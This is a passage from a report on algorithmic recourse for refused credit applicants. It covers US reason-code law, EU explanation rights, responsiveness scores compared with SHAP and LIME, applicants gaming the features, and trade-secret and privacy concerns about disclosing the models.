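Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that recourse advice assumes the system behind it is fair and reliable, and leaves the refused person to adapt. Telling a teacher that she would have got the loan as an engineer ignores discrimination in hiring and the cost of retraining. Advice to cut non-essential spending depends on a judgement about what is essential, which may not allow for church donations or family gatherings. Tools that allocate healthcare can be biased because their data reflect a history of unequal access to care, which an individual patient cannot change. Asking whole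 groups to act together might only move the burden onto people who are already marginalised.

Ji adds that disadvantaged people are least able to bear the consequences of bad guidance, because they have less room to experiment, fewer people they can trust for advice and more to lose. One of Ji's proposals is that institutions should acknowledge and repair the loss when people give up other options to follow guidance that then fails them. A bank that accepted this duty would have to make amends to an applicant who changed jobs on its advice and then faced a higher threshold.

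Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would keep recourse advice, but they want every refusal to come with an explanation of the main reasons, and any advice to be labelled as a recommendation. The teacher could then see that the bank counts her profession against her, and object.

Defenders of recourse can also point out that measuring it puts pressure on institutions. If a test finds refusals that applicants cannot reverse, the lender has grounds to replace the model before using it. Gupta and colleagues reject the complaint that equalising recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged people, because it assumes the bar was set correctly. A large difference between groups in the effort recourse takes may be evidence that the bar reflects structural disadvantage.

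This is a good reply for audits, provided the lender or a regulator acts on the results. It does much less for the person who gets a letter, since she still has to do the work. It also doesn't justify the target. For that, the bank would need evidence that people below its threshold are less likely to repay, and it would have to lend to some of them to find out, because it has no repayment records for the people it refuses.

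## What decision-makers disclose, and what the law requires

A bank may want refused applicants to come back as good customers, but what it tells them depends largely on the law. In the United States, a refused borrower typically gets a letter that gives the reasons in a few short phrases, such as "income" or "length of employment". A one-step method would also give target figures, and a multi-step method would add the order in which to make the changes.

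### Reason codes in American credit notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, requires creditors to explain refusals. Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes them with official comments in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

A creditor has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must either give specific reasons for a refusal or explain that she has 60 days to ask for them. Saying that she missed the qualifying score isn't enough. Each reason must describe a factor that the creditor actually scored, and the creditor can't leave out a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of her car.

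These rules help her find errors and signs of discrimination, but they do little to help her act. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The comments don't require a specific number of reasons, but they state that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

They also describe two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants, and list the factors on which she falls furthest short. With invented averages for the bank used throughout this report, the two methods give different answers:

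| Feature | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Her shortfall | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Debt | −6 | −6 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Years in the job | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bank would list income and length of employment under the first method, and debt and income under the second. Both letters would be accurate and lawful. But the first omits debt, even though paying off $10,000 would get her the loan. It also lists two factors that conflict, because taking a better-paid job elsewhere would reset her length of employment.

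In one situation, Regulation B does require the creditor to tell the applicant what to do. If an application is incomplete and the creditor chooses to ask for the missing information, it must specify what is missing, set a reasonable deadline and warn the applicant what happens if she misses it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want a similar instruction, with an action and a date, in every refusal letter.

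A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies to anyone who acts on a credit report, including employers, landlords and insurers. A creditor that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The creditor must still give the reasons that ECOA requires, so an applicant may get one set of reasons for her credit score and another for the lender's refusal.

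### The withdrawn circulars

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that creditors owe these explanations even when they use algorithms too complex for them to understand. A second circular, in 2023, covered the sample forms that many lenders use, which include a checklist of common reasons. It warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the list if it wasn't the real one (Federal Register, 2024). If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

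This matters for recourse as well as honesty. A teacher who is told that her income is too low may spend a year seeking a raise, when it was her profession that counted against her in the model.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), along with 65 other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but will not rely on the documents while it reviews them.

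The duty itself survives. The circulars imposed no legal requirements of their own, and the rule against ticking the nearest reason comes from Regulation B's official comments. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, in the version online in August 2026, still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complex models. Regulation B did change in July 2026, but not in its rules on notices. The three major changes listed in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concern other matters. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.)

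One of those changes does affect what an applicant can do with the reasons a lender gives her. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not cover practices that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm a protected group. An applicant who learns that her profession counted against her, and thinks this disadvantages women, has a weaker case under the Act than before.

Lenders have also lost the most detailed official guidance on how specific a reason must be when a model uses unusual data. The NCLC (2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, but a lender that gives vague reasons probably faces less risk from the federal regulator than it did in 2024.

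### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can at least have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data that an organisation holds about them and, where the organisation makes decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

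The EU's Court of Justice has since made both articles more useful to people seeking credit. Case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, began when a lender refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA disclosed the person's score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the person could have been left without an explanation, because the lender would have had the duty to give one but not the information.

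Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have led to a different result.

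This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed with the GDPR in mind, but the Court offered it as one acceptable form of explanation and did not require it. The judgment does not limit it to changes the person could make, so a statement that an older customer would have got the contract would presumably count.

The third European right, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, comes from the EU's AI Act. It applies when a decision relied on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and affects someone significantly and, in their view, adversely. That person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whose file a loan officer reviewed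 after a model had scored it. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed part of the Act for some uses, including credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For these uses, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the duties for high-risk systems, now start on 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. The Omnibus did not move that article's date, so the right has formally applied since August 2026.

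Article 86 may bind very few lenders so far. Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the postponed part of the Act, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The amended Article 111 gives lenders a stronger argument. If a high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III takes effect in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts a credit model in use today until it is significantly redesigned after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since Article 86 protects the people affected and imposes few duties on a system's designers. Until a court does, refused borrowers in Europe are probably safer relying on the GDPR.

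None of these laws requires an organisation to tell people how to get a different decision:

| Law | Reasons | End state | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Yes, the principal ones | No | No, apart from requests for missing information |
| FCRA | Yes, the key factors behind a credit score | No | No |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, how the system used the person's data | Not required, but a counterfactual may be enough | No |
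| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, the main elements of the decision | No | No |

### How often the reasons would help

A lender that must give reasons could choose ones that the applicant can use. Cheon and colleagues propose doing this with a responsiveness score, the share of the possible changes to a feature that would reverse the decision:

score of feature j = (changes to j that lead to approval) ÷ (all changes to j that the person could make)

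Each change includes its side effects on other features. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. She could reduce her loans to two, one or none, and the model would approve her with two or none but, oddly, not with one, so her number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would be enough alone, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't choose to change it. The lender would list the guarantor first and the loans second, and leave out age.

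The program computes the scores by running the classifier on lists of reachable states, as in *Prediction without Preclusion*, but it uses a separate list for each feature and a random sample where a full list is impractical.

Cheon and colleagues compared these scores with two common ways of finding the most important features. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on inputs similar to one person's. SHAP divides a person's score among the features with a formula from game theory. For a score that adds up points, as the invented bank's does, SHAP ranks features the same way as the second method in Regulation B's comments if its baseline is the average of all applicants.

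They generated lists of up to four reasons for people refused by models trained on three public lending datasets. The table shows the results for logistic regression. The first column gives the share of refused people who could have got approval by changing one feature, which is the largest share that any list of separate reasons could help. The other columns show how many people got a list with at least one feature that would have been enough on its own.

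| Dataset | Could succeed with one feature | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home loans | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the FICO data, 77% of SHAP lists contained no feature that would have helped if changed alone. Most of these failures came from the model, because 59% of refused people had no such feature for any list to name. SHAP named one for just over half of the rest. On German Credit, the failures came mostly from SHAP's choice of reasons, because nearly three-quarters of refused people had a useful feature and SHAP never named one. Removing features that nobody can change helped on all three datasets but left large gaps on two.

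The researchers generated these lists themselves rather than taking them from lenders' letters. Cheon and colleagues report that lenders widely use both methods to write their notices, but a real lender's results could be better or worse, depending on its model and choice of reasons.

Even a useful reason can mislead if it omits the direction or amount of change needed. In a further test on Give Me Some Credit, with a more flexible model, 48.1% of SHAP lists included monthly income. Changing income alone could reverse the decision in only 20.6% of those cases, and 10.7% of cases required the person to earn less. One applicant who earned $4,100 a month would have been approved only if that income fell by at least $581. Another, who used 99% of her available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. Fewer than 7% of the lists included a feature that would reliably help if the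 person changed it far enough in the direction most people would expect.

Responsiveness scores would put more useful features on the list, but the ranking depends on which changes count as possible. Suppose the invented bank's applicant could raise her income in steps of $5,000 up to $80,000, or cut her debt in steps of $5,000 to zero. Six of the eight possible raises would get her the loan, and so would three of the four repayments, so both features score 0.75. If the bank considers up to ten years in the job, seven of the nine possible values would get her the loan, so time in the job scores 0.78 and ranks first. If the bank considers only up to five years, it scores 0.5 and ranks last. The score counts every possible change equally, even a wait of nine more years that would be of little use to her. Cheon and colleagues suggest a version that takes costs into account, but that again raises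 the question of who sets them.

They also propose that lenders replace SHAP and LIME with responsiveness scores and give no reasons to people who cannot change the decision, notifying developers or regulators instead. American law would not allow this, because Regulation B requires reasons for every refusal and forbids leaving out a principal one. A list of responsive features would not tell the 62-year-old whom no amount of savings could help that her age counted against her, which she would need to know to complain. A lender could send both lists, one labelled as what counted against her and the other as what might help.

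### Gaming and real improvement

Lenders' most common reason for disclosing less is that applicants who know the rule can satisfy it without becoming any safer to lend to. Suppose the invented bank tells its applicant that she would qualify with $10,000 less debt. She borrows the money from an uncle, pays off half her recorded debt and gets the loan, although she still owes as much in total.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models that change what they predict. It gives the example of a family that buys more books after learning that the number of books at home helps predict a student's success. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If enough borrowers copied the invented applicant, low recorded debt would predict repayment less well. When the bank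 retrained its model, debt would get less weight, and people who had paid off their debts out of their earnings would benefit less.

Retraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because applicants can respond to the new model too. Under some conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that best fits the behaviour it causes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a stable model need not be the best one, because a different model might cause better behaviour. A bank could therefore gain by choosing a rule that fits its past data slightly less well but relies on things people can improve only by becoming safer borrowers.

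Disclosure does harm when a feature is easy to change without affecting repayment, but the best reply to this argument for secrecy is that lenders can verify the feature or drop it. Secrecy also works less well than lenders might hope. Shavit and Moses queried an online score estimator and, without seeing the formula, found a strategy of opening several credit cards early. People with the time and skill to search can find such strategies, while everyone else has only the reason codes.

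A lender often can't tell which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it. People who have had a savings account for ten years may repay because they are careful with money, and opening an account to please the bank doesn't make someone careful.

Almost all the recourse methods described so far would accept the uncle's loan as readily as a real repayment, because they aim only to change the classifier's decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) recommends actions that make the good outcome itself more likely, in this case repayment, and not just a better score. The method needs a causal model that includes repayment as well as the features, so it faces all the difficulties of learning causal models. The advice may also take an applicant more effort to follow, since the easiest way to pass is often not the easiest way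 to become a better borrower. If the bank's score relies on features that correlate with repayment but don't cause it, she could become a safer borrower and still be refused.

### Copying and privacy

Lenders and credit agencies also treat their models as trade secrets. A competitor learns little from a list of reason codes beyond the names of some features. Exact end states reveal more, and three were enough to work out the ratio of the invented bank's weights. Ustun and colleagues suggest working out how many answers a lender can safely give, which would let it disclose one or two to each applicant.

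In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't give companies a blanket right to refuse on trade secret grounds. Giving the information to an authority or court would also let an expert check for manipulated recourse, which an applicant can't detect from a single letter. But the procedure is slow, and few people will go to court over being refused a €10 phone contract.

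Other customers' privacy is a problem mainly for methods that show people real records, such as FACE. A lender can avoid the problem by using a solver or a trained policy instead, so it doesn't justify withholding advice.

### Whether a plan gives away more than an end state

Although a plan describes more states than a single counterfactual, the counterfactual can reveal more of the model and so be more useful to someone trying to copy it. The invented bank's one-step answer, an income of $55,000 with everything else unchanged, is exactly on the decision boundary. Its lowest-cost plan is to change to a job that pays $55,000 and then repay $5,000. If the applicant assumes that both steps are necessary, she learns that after the job change the bank would refuse her with $20,000 of debt and approve her with $15,000. The boundary is at about $16,667, but she knows only that it lies between those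 two amounts.

Plans with many small steps locate the boundary more precisely, because the last refused state and the first accepted one are close together. The earlier steps add little, since each shows only that one more state is refused. A program that reads the model only around one person's path, such as Small and colleagues', also reveals nothing about how the model treats people elsewhere.

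Repeated advice is riskier for the lender because each answer can disclose more about its model. An applicant who can consult a policy after every step gets a new answer each time their position changes, and StEP's users may come back a dozen times or more. A readable program like FARE's discloses even more, since it prints conditions that approximate when each action works. A lender could limit how often people ask, but applicants whose plans change, such as those whose salary turned out lower than planned, most need to ask again.

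Much of the information a plan adds is about the world rather than the model, such as which jobs pay more, how long a course takes, and which steps must come first. A bank has little reason to keep any of that secret. It could even leave out the target figures and write, "Stay in your job for two more years, ask for a raise of $5,000, and apply again." If the applicant did this and her debt stayed the same, she would score 9 − 6 + 3 = 6 and pass. She would learn less about the formula than she would from a list of exact end states, but she would also learn less about why the bank refused her, and she could not tell whether it had recorded her debt correctly. A lender that sent only the plan would still have to give her its reasons for refusing.
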